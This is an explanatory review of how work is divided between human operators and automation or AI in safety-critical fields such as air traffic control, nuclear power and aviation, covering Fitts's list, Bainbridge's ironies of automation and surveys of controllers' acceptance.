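# Dividing Work Between Humans and AI in Safety-Critical Jobs, and How It Affects Adoption

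## What role allocation and adoption mean in safety-critical work

Role allocation means deciding which parts of a job a machine does, which parts a person does, and which of them has the final say. Older engineering texts call it function allocation. Organisations face this decision whenever they bring automation, today often artificial intelligence (AI), into work where a mistake can kill people, such as controlling air traffic, flying an airliner, running a nuclear plant or reading scans for cancer. The operator is the trained person who does or supervises such work. Operators may welcome a new system, ignore it, or rely on it so heavily that they miss its mistakes. Researchers in psychology, engineering and medicine have asked how far the division of work influences that response.

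Automation has more than one definition. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), written by an advisory body to the US government, defines it as a device or system that does, partly or fully, something a human operator used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, covers only functions that a machine performs independently. The wider definition suits AI tools better, since many of them do only part of a job. One consequence of it, the Council pointed out, is that people stop thinking of a machine as automation once it has done the whole of a task for long enough. People no longer call a car's starter motor automation, for example, though drivers once turned a crank by hand.

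### Why errors are rare and hard to learn from

Work is safety-critical when a failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. In the established industries such failures are rare, largely because engineers put one safeguard behind another. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a simplified example. A controller loses the radar picture if the antennas, the computers, the displays or the controller's own attention fails. But the computers fail only if the main machine and its backup go down together, which is much less likely than a single failure.

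Dangerous errors are rare in safety-critical work, so it is hard to tell whether a change has made the work safer. Suppose a new tool makes a dangerous error once in a million uses. A trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of catching one. If the trial finds none, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), which is 300 times the assumed rate. Learning the error rate from accidents is unacceptable when one collision can kill everyone on board two aircraft.

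Calculation can't fill the gap completely. The National Research Council warned in 1998 against trusting figures such as a reliability of 0.997, because the uncertainty around an estimate so close to 1 is usually very large. Analysts also leave out failures they cannot imagine. The Council doubted that any analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger. It thought software and people were the two hardest components to quantify.

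Automation tends to leave people watching for unexpected, infrequent events, a task they are especially bad at. The Council listed this task among controllers' vulnerabilities, along with projecting complicated flight paths forward in time. It rated controllers highly at solving problems, especially those that call for creativity or knowledge from a distant field. Such comparisons go back to Fitts's list, a mid-century inventory of what humans and machines each do better. An operator who hands over the routine work may be left watching for rare failures, even though these comparisons seem to suggest an obvious way to divide the work.

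### Two converging aircraft

Two aircraft are flying at the same height on paths that will bring them too close together in a few minutes. Designers could give an AI system a small part of the work of keeping them apart, or nearly all of it.

| Version | What the machine does | Last stage it takes over | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Displays both aircraft | Gathering information | They keep converging |
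| (b) | Warns of the conflict | Analysing information | They keep converging |
| (c) | Proposes a turn for one aircraft | Choosing an action | They keep converging |
| (d) | Sends the turn unless the controller objects in time | Carrying out the action | One aircraft turns |
| (e) | Sends the turn and reports afterwards | Carrying out the action | One aircraft turns |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the four stages in the table in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work rather than just replacing it. For example, the controller looks for conflicts in version (a), but in version (d) has limited time to check a solution they didn't devise, which takes a different skill.

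Versions (d) and (e) reach the same stage, so engineers distinguish them by level. The Council's 1998 scale for decisions runs from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it acts alone and ignores the human. Proposing a single option, as in (c), is level 4. Acting once the human approves is level 5, allowing a limited time for a veto before acting is level 6, and acting first and then always informing the human is level 7. The step from 5 to 6 reverses the effect of silence, so a turn that would be blocked at level 5 if a distracted controller didn't respond would go ahead at level 6.

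Stage and level together give the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage or works at a higher level within a stage. Degrees can only be ranked, so nobody can say that (d) is twice as automated as (b), and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, a display that hides every aircraft it classifies as irrelevant is more automated at an early stage, while a tool that only lists six possible turns is more automated at a later one, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

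Decision authority is the right to make the final choice. The controller has it in versions (a) to (c), keeps it in (d) only until the time for objecting runs out, and does not have it in (e). Responsibility for the result is separate, since an employer or a court may hold the controller responsible in all five versions, even (e), where the controller learns of the turn after it happens.

Authority also differs from autonomy, the machine's ability to carry on without further instructions. An autopilot can fly for hours, yet the pilot can take over at once. The National Research Council used "authority" only for machine functions that the operator cannot override. Its example was the Airbus A320, whose software keeps the aircraft within set flight limits that the crew can exceed only by switching off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and Boeing 777 have comparable protections, but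 their crews can override the limits.

How much authority to give the machine depends partly on the consequences of a wrong decision. In 1998 the Council contrasted passing an aircraft to the next controller, where the consequences are easy to predict, with sending an instruction to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may get it wrong. It wanted lower levels of automation for decisions like the second. By that reasoning, version (c) is easier to defend than (e), even if the machine computes the same turn in both.

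A machine that helps one operator can leave another with a worse picture of the traffic. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that directs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The National Research Council reported that pilots following its advice were climbing or descending nearly twice as far as the manual specified, 600 feet instead of 300, and sometimes more than 1,000. That took them into the flight levels above or below, and they did not always tell the controller, even afterwards. The Council also suspected that losing authority might affect controllers in much the same way whether that authority went to pilots or to a computer.

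### Four things called adoption

Engelbert and Graeml (2014), in *IT acceptance*, showed that well-known researchers of new technology use "adoption" and "acceptance" interchangeably. In safety-critical work, these words refer to at least four different events.

An air traffic organisation may buy version (c) and install it at every desk, but little can be inferred about the controllers from this purchase, because they may have had no part in it. A controller who says in a survey that the tool is welcome is expressing acceptance, which *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (2026) gives in its common definition as willingness to use a technology for the tasks it is meant to support. If the controller then consults the tool on most shifts, that is daily use. Reliance is acting on the tool's output in a given case, and a controller who consults it on most shifts may or may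 not send the turn it proposes for two particular aircraft. Adoption, in the sense that matters for policy, is the introduction of a system together with its continued use, so it includes the purchase and the daily use but not the survey answer.

A tool can be deployed or liked without being used well. Management can require it while experienced air traffic controllers go on resolving conflicts before its advice appears, so the logs show the system running even though it affects no decisions. Or controllers can like it so much that they send its turns without checking them, including one that steers an aircraft away from a second and toward a third they had forgotten. A survey of controllers' opinions would count this second group as the success. More reliance is not always better, because a controller who rejects a bad turn is using the tool well.

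In *Moderating Effects of Voluntariness on the Actual Use of Electronic Health Records*, Chiu and Ku (2015) surveyed 93 physiotherapists in Hong Kong hospitals about a records system with two parts. One part, for notes on patients' progress, was optional, and only eight people used it for about half their cases or more. The other, for registering attendance, was compulsory for the 57 who worked on inpatient wards. But the task was essentially scanning a form, and some therapists had a clerk do it. The hospital got its data either way, so a count of completed registrations would not have shown who was using the system.

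### The technology acceptance model

Most surveys of willingness rest, openly or not, on the technology acceptance model. The model grew out of *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), which proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether people take up a computer system: perceived usefulness, the belief that the system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. *From safety to efficiency* (2025), a study of municipal home care, describes the model as a sequence in which the system's design, the training and how the system is introduced shape these beliefs, the beliefs shape a person's attitude and intention, and intention leads to use.

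Davis tested the two scales on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated with current use at 0.63 and with expected future use at 0.85. Ease of use correlated less strongly, at 0.45 and 0.59, and in his analysis it appeared to matter mainly because an easy system seems more useful. These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but the users themselves reported their current use and predicted their future use, so people who thought well of a program may simply have given higher answers throughout.

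Later versions added social pressure and practical support, but they still explain intentions better than behaviour. According to *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* (2023), a leading successor explains about 70 per cent of the variation in employees' intention to use a technology, but at most about 50 per cent in their use of it.

The larger difficulty for safety-critical work is that the model assumes people can choose whether to use a system. A controller cannot decline the radar display, and a nurse cannot switch to private paper records because the hospital's software is slow. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, noted that researchers had tested the model mainly where use was voluntary. In their field study of a system that bank staff had to use, they found different relationships among the model's variables.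 Chiu and Ku also found different predictors for compulsory and voluntary use. Ease of use was associated with doing the compulsory task oneself, and support from the organisation was associated with using the optional notes. The second result is weak because only eight people used the notes, and researchers have not settled whether compulsion makes each factor matter more or less.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from family doctors. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko, 2026) reviewed 65 studies covering 24,994 general practitioners in 14 countries. Views of usefulness were positive in 56 of the studies. Views of ease of use were positive in none and negative in 43, yet doctors were using the technology in 63 of the 65. The review concluded that doctors use these tools "because they must". High usefulness ratings are compatible with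 the model, so the review doesn't refute it. But when nearly everyone uses a system, use varies too little for beliefs to explain it. Only seven of the studies concerned AI or decision support, and most of the rest dealt with technology such as records and video consultations, so the review is better evidence about compulsory software than about sharing decisions with a machine.

*Performance Evaluation of an Information Technology Intervention* (2020), on a hospital charging system in Taiwan, favours user satisfaction over use as a measure when managers require staff to use the system. *User‐Centered Evaluation of Healthcare Information System Utilization* (2026) found that, in an Iranian hospital where use was compulsory, a good match between the system and the staff's needs was associated with both satisfaction and use. Satisfaction is informative about a charging system, but it is not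 enough in the converging-aircraft example, because a controller can be satisfied with a tool that is wrong once a month.

### Effects on the operator

Three terms describe how a system can affect its operators, whether or not they wanted it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. A controller may send a bad turn because the machine proposed it, or miss a conflict because no warning came. Situation awareness is an operator's current understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. After a morning of version (e), a controller may see every aircraft on the screen but have little idea why one has just turned. Deskilling is the loss of an operator's own ability after a machine takes over the practice that maintained it, and it may go unnoticed until the machine stops working.

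All three plausibly depend on which version of the machine the controller has, and the controller's willingness to work with it may too. Some researchers look for a tipping point, a degree of automation beyond which operators no longer accept the system. But operators don't necessarily work safely with a division they like, and an employer can impose one they dislike.

Another dispute is over how quickly to introduce automation. In 1980 researchers argued that automation was entering airliner cockpits faster than anyone could understand its effects on crews. The National Research Council took a middle course in 1998. It said that a tool should not be used just because it is available, and asked for experiments with operators in simulators, gradual introduction, and close monitoring of the first experience in service. These steps take time, and accidents that the system might have prevented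 can happen in the meantime.

Does the division of roles change whether operators accept a system, use it and work safely with it? And should adoption wait for evidence of its effects on operators?

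## Theories of dividing work by strengths, and their critics

The usual rule for dividing work between people and machines is to give each the tasks it does better. The best-known source of this rule is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). Ten American psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, wrote the report for the planners of the country's future air traffic control system. It compared people with the machines of the day and listed eleven abilities.

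| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
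| Reasoning from particular cases to general principles | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists offered the list as a starting point. They cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers might later build, and that some of their comparisons were little better than informed opinion. They thought that dividing a particular job would take far more specific information about both people and machines, and would also depend on money, training and maintenance, which they mostly left aside.

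The same chapter argues against the division that later became common, in which a machine runs the process and a person watches it. People with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and a controller who hasn't been following the traffic cannot make sensible decisions when the machine breaks down. Fitts and his co-authors wanted human work to be active and interesting, partly because activity preserves skill. They noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some ability to fly by hand. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that could, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute the claim that people monitor badly, and the authors asked for research on it in power plants and at military lookout posts.

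Jordan, an early critic, pointed out in 1963 that comparing people with machines tends to remove the person altogether, because once engineers can describe a human ability precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine to match it. Fitts had granted much of this in 1962, when he also called his attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading. A later defence is that the list describes what engineers do and is not a design method. On this view, engineers automate a function when a machine outperforms people at it, and otherwise leave it alone.

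For decades, the list described fairly well how work was divided. Machines took over data collection and routine control, while people kept diagnosis and planning. But in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe that AI and related systems now rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. They suggest that choosing between fixed human and machine columns may no longer have a place in allocating tasks.

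### The arithmetic of a perfect split

An invented example illustrates the rule's expected benefit. Of 1,000 cases, 900 are routine and 100 are unusual. The AI gets 1 per cent of the routine cases and 20 per cent of the unusual ones wrong, while the human gets 3 per cent of the routine cases and 8 per cent of the unusual ones wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors on routine cases | Errors on unusual cases | Total |
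|---|---|---|---|
| The human does everything | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| The AI does everything | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Perfect split: AI takes routine cases, human takes unusual ones | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Same split, but 30 unusual cases go to the AI by mistake | 9 | 11.6 | about 21 |
| Perfect split, but the human now errs on 20 per cent of unusual cases | 9 | 20 | 29 |

The perfect split produces fewer errors than either of the simpler arrangements because each party works only on the cases it handles better. But someone has to know beforehand which cases are unusual. If 30 of the unusual cases look routine and go to the AI, it gets 6 of those wrong, the human gets 5.6 of the remaining 70 wrong, and the total number of errors rises to about 21. Each unusual case sent to the AI adds 0.12 expected errors (20 per cent minus 8), while each routine case sent to the human adds only 0.02. Passing doubtful cases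 to the human therefore reduces expected errors as long as more than one in seven of them is unusual.

A larger problem is that the split changes the human's work. Someone who used to see 1,000 cases now sees 100, and no longer sees the routine ones that made the unusual ones stand out. If lack of practice raises the human's error rate on unusual cases from 8 per cent to 20, the perfect split produces 29 errors, the same as the AI alone. At 14 per cent, the split loses half its advantage over the AI alone. Under the rule, the human's error rate is fixed at 8 per cent, but it may depend on how much of the work they keep. The calculation also gives every error equal weight, although in safety-critical work errors on the unusual cases may be the ones that cause deaths.

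### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the human's performance might decline. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Most of what remains is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

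Laboratory studies of such monitoring had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the 1,000-case example, a person checking the AI's routine work would meet one error in every hundred cases. It is also odd for an employer to install a machine because it makes decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is making them properly.

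Taking over requires skill and a current picture of the process, and automation reduces both. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were depending on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

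An accident two years later fits her argument. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a Communications of the ACM article that applies her paper to AI, cites China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985, the pilot of this Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented and lost control, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet towards the ocean. A single case makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how common it is.

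Bainbridge still considered automation necessary in some cases, since only an automatic response can deal with failures that develop within seconds. For slower failures she suggested alarms, simulator training and control systems that fail obviously, since a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She also suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. The 1,000-case example gives a rough idea of how much such practice could help. If the human keeps 200 of the routine cases, the total rises from 17 errors to 21. But if this practice keeps the human's error rate on unusual cases at 8 per cent instead of 20, it prevents 12 errors while adding 4. Only measurement can settle whether 200 cases, or even 20, would be enough.

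Another reply is to remove the emergency instead of preparing someone for it. Dickerson and colleagues point out that in large water-cooled reactors the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor heats up, which gives operators time, and that some newer designs may be safe enough without any human action. But people still build and maintain these reactors, so a dangerous mistake may instead happen during maintenance, when no operator is watching for it. For example, a valve that a technician leaves closed after a test could weaken a cooling system that is supposed to work by natural circulation alone.

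Bainbridge's 1983 paper also touches on adoption, describing an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with skill, since operators who keep their skill know they can take over if necessary, and without it the job is "very boring but very responsible". Monitoring also lowers their status. This is one anecdote about an unnamed plant, and the operators may have had other reasons. She also cited earlier work in which people let a computer assign most of the tasks when the load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy, which is presumably when its designers expected it to be most useful.

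### The objection to substitution

Bainbridge's argument doesn't rule out allocation, since a designer could try to choose a division that keeps operators in practice. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the idea itself. (MABA-MABA is a nickname for lists like Fitts's, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) Such lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of work without changing the rest. According to Dekker and Woods, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what misses the main effects of automation. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

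In the example of the two converging aircraft, a controller who receives a proposed turn must check it, learn when the tool tends to be wrong, and decide what to do when its answer differs from their own. Bainbridge described a study in which computer help made performance worse for much the same reason. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

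But designers still have to decide what a machine will do. Lintern, another researcher in the field, replied that researchers who abandon the question can't expect engineers to take them seriously. Advice to make machines good team players doesn't settle whether to automate a particular function, and it is hard to test because it rules out few results. The critics' objection most weakens forecasts that use error rates from the old arrangement. The calculations in the table are still valid if researchers measure the human's error rate again after the AI has taken over the routine cases.

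In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term to the field of human factors itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. They define an irony as a solution that makes the problem bigger. On that view, a remedy such as simulator training needs the same scrutiny as the automation it is meant to correct.

Some engineers respond by letting the division change during the work. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that determine from moment to moment whether the person or the robot should lead. In nuclear power, adaptive automation similarly adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change, for instance when the operator's workload rises. This could give operators practice in quiet periods, but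 they also have to keep track of which tasks the machine is doing. Bainbridge had noted that people who don't know which tasks the computer is handling have the same problems as a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. Dickerson and colleagues cite an evaluation that found US nuclear guidance insufficient on what should trigger a change and how the operator's role shifts with it.

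### Responsibility without authority

A division of work can suit the abilities of both human and machine and still leave the operator responsible for something the machine decides. Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied this mismatch in a project for NASA from 2006 to 2010. The final report, Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, compares four ways of dividing the work as an airliner descends to land.

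In the most automated version, which nobody had yet introduced, air traffic instructions go by data link straight into the flight management computer, which works out the path and flies the aircraft along it. The pilot handles the flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and checklists, but must also verify the state of the aircraft, confirm that the computer has the correct route, and monitor whether the height and speed restrictions can be met. Nobody explicitly assigned these checks to the pilot, who has to make them because the pilot remains responsible for functions over which the computer has authority. In existing cockpits, by contrast, the pilot enters each cleared altitude by hand, and the setting serves as a visible reminder and prevents the aircraft from descending below that altitude.

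The researchers proposed eight kinds of measure for an allocation:

- the operator's workload
- whether the functions given to each party fit together coherently
- mismatches between responsibility and authority
- how often the machine interrupts
- how often the machine meets conditions outside its limits
- whether people can adapt their way of working to the situation
- how stable and predictable their work remains
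- how well the flight itself goes

They tested the measures on a computer model of a pilot. The simulation covered four allocations, four flight scenarios, three modes of thinking and three limits on how much the pilot could take on at once, for a total of 144 combinations. It could count the monitoring caused by mismatches separately from other monitoring. Because the pilot was a model, the results can show how much checking an allocation requires, but not whether real pilots would do it or accept it.

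Returning the final decision to the human does not necessarily fix the mismatch. Suppose a controller can reject any turn the tool proposes, but has four seconds to do so and cannot see how the tool chose it. The controller formally has the authority to decide, and an inquiry would probably treat the decision as theirs, but they have little chance of using that authority well.

### Designing for interdependence

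Coactive design starts from the help people and machines can give each other. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed the method for work with robots and published a full account in 2014. The designer breaks the job into small tasks and asks who could perform each one and whether the other could help. Some help is essential because neither can do the task alone, and some is optional but makes the result more reliable. The designer then turns each useful form of help into a requirement for the system. For example, the person may need to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, or redirect it, and the machine may need similar information about the person.

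With the converging aircraft, the controller could mark one aircraft as unable to turn because its pilot has reported bad weather on the side it would turn toward, and the tool could search for a solution that leaves that aircraft's path unchanged. If the controller devises a turn instead, the tool could check it against traffic further away. In both cases the controller and the tool share the task of finding a solution, and Fitts's two columns don't include shared tasks.

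Having the human and the AI both answer every case can produce fewer errors than dividing the cases perfectly between them. Suppose both answer all 100 unusual cases, each case has a yes-or-no answer, and their errors are independent. At error rates of 8 and 20 per cent, both will be wrong on 1.6 cases and they will disagree on about 25. A human who always keeps their own answer makes 8 errors, as before. A human who picks the right answer in 90 per cent of the disagreements makes about 4, and one who always accepts the AI's answer makes 20. The benefit depends on how well people resolve disagreements. It also shrinks if the human and the AI tend to err on the same cases, because they will then agree on more wrong answers.

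In 2022, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took up the related idea of teams in *Human-AI Teaming*, a report for the US Air Force. Its committee expected AI to remain unable to handle many complex or novel situations alone, and thought it useful to design people and AI systems as a team, with attention to how they coordinate and share an understanding of the situation. It held that people should be in charge, not equal members, for ethical and practical reasons, and it set out a long programme of research that such teams still needed.

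Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has argued that AI is better treated as a tool than as a teammate. People are responsible for what happens when they use a tool, but the word "teammate" can suggest that the machine shares the responsibility. He also thinks the word encourages designers to imitate human colleagues instead of exploiting the ways machines differ from people. Defenders of teaming can reply that, whatever it is called, a system that plans, warns and changes its behaviour needs a kind of coordination that a hammer does not.

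The article in Communications of the ACM keeps the idea of a partnership but makes the AI a co-pilot to a human pilot, who makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. It acknowledges that human oversight doesn't always lead to better outcomes, because machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Both sides want people in charge, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The choice of metaphor could still affect the design, such as whether the machine may interrupt a controller or only answer when asked.

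### Assessing the human role before the interface

In practice, much of allocation still depends on expert judgement. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed methods that had appeared since 1983, the year of the research that their agency's guidance mainly relies on, and found that many were qualitative and descriptive. Under a rule the agency drafted in October 2024, companies seeking a licence for a new reactor would have to document how they allocate the reactor's safety functions, including those they leave to its physics.

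*Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) narrowed about 10,000 papers to 17 for close analysis and sorted them into five themes: coordination, trust, approaches to allocation, design frameworks (including coactive design) and human safety. Several of the frameworks had done well in simulations. The themes did not include whether operators kept using the resulting systems.

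In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) present a Swiss method that aims to assess the operator's future job before anyone designs an interface. They developed it within AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. They argue that no interface can fix a role that people are psychologically unable to perform, and that supervising AI gets harder as the AI improves because its remaining errors look more plausible.

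A team of experienced practitioners, psychologists and AI specialists first records how people actually do the task, what they need to know and how they learn it. The team then lists possible AI functions for each part of the task, separating those that support a person from those that replace one, and describes the human job that would remain. It rates that job low, medium or high on knowledge and on learning. A job scores high on knowledge if the person continuously applies the relevant expertise, and high on learning if they gain experience, reflect on it and can test improvements in practice. The team changes the AI functions and rates the job again until the role is acceptable, and only then designs the interface.

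Zinsli and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious company that plans heating and ventilation systems. If an AI analysed data from past projects and wrote the requirements for a new system, the staff would lack the background to check those requirements or plan the system afterwards. In the final division of work, the staff therefore do the analysis and write the requirements without AI support. In the planning stage, they propose options and the AI sets out the evidence for and against each one, so they keep using their expertise.

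This comes close to reversing Fitts's rule. Machines are good at searching large numbers of old records, but the method keeps that work with people so that they stay competent at the rest of the job. That is a considerable drawback, because the company wanted AI partly to use past quotations that were too numerous for its staff to go through. The researchers are still evaluating the method, so nobody yet knows whether jobs that score well keep people skilled, or willing to work with the system.

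### What the theories predict about adoption

Few of these writers set out to predict adoption, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. The predictions differ enough that evidence could favour some over others.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Division by strengths | Organisations automate a task once a machine does it better. Operators give up routine work readily and judgement reluctantly. | Operators refuse machines that clearly outperform them at routine work. |
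| Ironies of automation | Operators resist or bypass a system that leaves them only watching, especially if they doubt they could take over. | Operators remain content, and able to take over, after years of monitoring. |
| Objection to substitution | Opinions before a system arrives are a poor guide to its use, because the work itself changes. | Operators' early views on which tasks to hand over match their later use. |
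| Responsibility without authority | Operators check heavily, or refuse, when they must answer for decisions they do not control. | Acceptance stays the same whoever is responsible. |
| Interdependence | Operators accept even a high degree of automation if they can see, predict and redirect what it does. | At the same degree of automation, these features make no difference to use. |
| Assessing the role first | Operators stay willing for longer in jobs that keep their knowledge and learning active. | Jobs with high scores lose operators' support as fast as jobs with low ones. |

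The theories also imply different tipping points for operators. If Fitts's rule describes operators' preferences, the tipping point should vary by task and move as machines improve. Bainbridge's argument suggests that it comes where operators stop acting and mostly watch. In the example of the converging aircraft, that would be between the tool that proposes a turn and the one that sends it unless the controller objects. Coactive design implies that any tipping point depends on what the controller can see and change, so two systems with the same degree of automation could fall on opposite sides of it.

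## Surveys and interviews on which roles operators would give up

Most air traffic controllers, radiologists and nurses tell researchers that they would hand routine tasks to a machine and accept its advice, but want to make the decisions themselves. This fits the prediction from Fitts's rule that operators will readily give up routine work but are reluctant to give up judgement. Many also dislike the prospect of watching a machine, which fits Bainbridge's argument. These answers are weaker evidence about adoption, because many respondents were imagining systems they had never used.

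### Where controllers stop accepting automation

In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management* (University of New South Wales), Bekier looked for air traffic controllers' tipping point on a scale from no automation to full automation.

In the first of three experiments, controllers answered an online survey about two fictitious scenarios involving two new tools for automated decision-making. Bekier tested how well the usual predictors, such as age, trust and job satisfaction, predicted the controllers' willingness to accept the tools. These factors explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation. Predictions that used all of them would have a typical error only 2 to 4 per cent smaller than guessing the average for every controller. Which factors were useful also depended on the purpose of the tool.

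More than 90 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it probably came from ordinary inconsistency in people's answers about hypothetical tools, rather than from how the tools divided the work.

The survey did reveal a threshold at the point where the decision left the controller. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) summarises this research, reporting that few controllers approved of a tool that shifted decisions away from them, although they could accept one that organised the information for a decision. In the example of the two converging aircraft, controllers with these views would accept a tool that warns of the conflict, and probably one that proposes a turn. They would reject one that sends the turn instruction and tells the controller afterwards. It is less clear whether they would accept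 a tool that sends the instruction unless the controller objects in time, because the controller keeps the decision only briefly.

A threshold of this kind describes a group. Suppose 80 of 100 controllers would accept the tool that proposes a turn, and 30 would accept the one that acts unless someone stops it. Acceptance falls sharply between the two tools, but 20 controllers would refuse both and 30 would accept both. A manager who knew only the group's threshold would be wrong about the limits of those 50 controllers.

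Bekier's third experiment suggests that controllers don't draw the line there only to protect their jobs. The participants, who were not controllers, considered various levels of automation, and their tipping point came at the same level. They had no controller's job to protect and no expert knowledge of what the tools might get wrong. People in general may dislike leaving a serious decision to a machine, or the scale may encourage the answer because its most conspicuous step is the one where the machine takes over the decision. Experience can also move the tipping point. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people became less willing to accept high levels of automation after trying an automated aid.

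### Interviews with 20 controllers

For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers at one central European provider to find out what else might explain their willingness to accept automation. They chose the provider partly because its controllers already worked with a good deal of automation. The volunteers averaged 15 years' experience, and each answered six open questions in about half an hour.

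Controllers could give several answers to each question, so these figures are numbers of answers, not people. Of 39 answers on the most motivating parts of the job, 15 were about radar and related work, including six specifically about detecting and resolving conflicts. Another nine were about the challenge. Of 24 answers on the parts they disliked, nine were about having no traffic, and only two were about monotonous or repetitive tasks. In six answers, controllers said that nothing was negative.

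Bekier and colleagues concluded that controllers want automation to remove boring, standard tasks and leave conflict resolution to them. They thought providers would find it easier to automate flight data management and standard handovers between controllers than conflict resolution, which controllers find motivating. This is plausible, but none of the six questions was directly about which tasks controllers would give up, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the controllers said they enjoyed. Their most common complaint was also about having too little to do, and automating the standard tasks could make quiet shifts even duller.

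The last question was whether automation could "today" perform the core tasks better than a human, and all 20 controllers said no. Bekier and colleagues acknowledged that the question was leading and that the sample was small and came from a single provider. Even if the sample had been random, about one in seven of all controllers could disagree and a unanimous answer from 20 would still be plausible (at 95 per cent confidence). The controllers may also have been right about the technology of the time, so their answer need not show prejudice against machines. It is weak evidence of whether they would refuse a system that had outperformed them in a test.

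The controllers also described the features they would insist on in a new system. Of their 51 answers, 27 concerned ease of use, 13 the quality of the software and 11 its fitness for the task. Their most common complaint about their existing tools was also that they were hard to use. A tool can therefore be unpopular because it is hard to use, even if it leaves every decision to the controller. But when Bekier later tested these three factors on the people who were not controllers, they predicted acceptance only very weakly.

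### Controllers who expect to become the backup

Svensson and Peukert surveyed 113 Swedish controllers and held workshops with 35. The controllers expected more automation, a higher workload, less safety and poorer situation awareness in future. The expected loss of situation awareness was the largest of these four changes relative to how much individual answers differed.

They liked tools that detect conflicts, and several asked for one that would give routine clearances to inbound aircraft, which take up time with every arrival. But they did not want to become a machine's backup, having to take over when it failed and handle heavier and more complex traffic than today's. Svensson and Peukert thought the technology was developing in that direction.

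Even routine clearances may be harder to hand over than they seem, because clearing an inbound aircraft could be one of the moments when the controller takes note of it. If so, handing over the task would save time but somewhat reduce the situation awareness that the same controllers feared losing. Asking people which tasks bore them does not show whether those tasks also keep them informed.

Svensson and Rönnberg (2022), in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, analysed what the same 113 controllers said about working with a machine. The controllers agreed more strongly that the machine should only offer suggestions than that it should decide without them or take control from them. They also considered it more important to be able to take control from the machine than to hand control to it.

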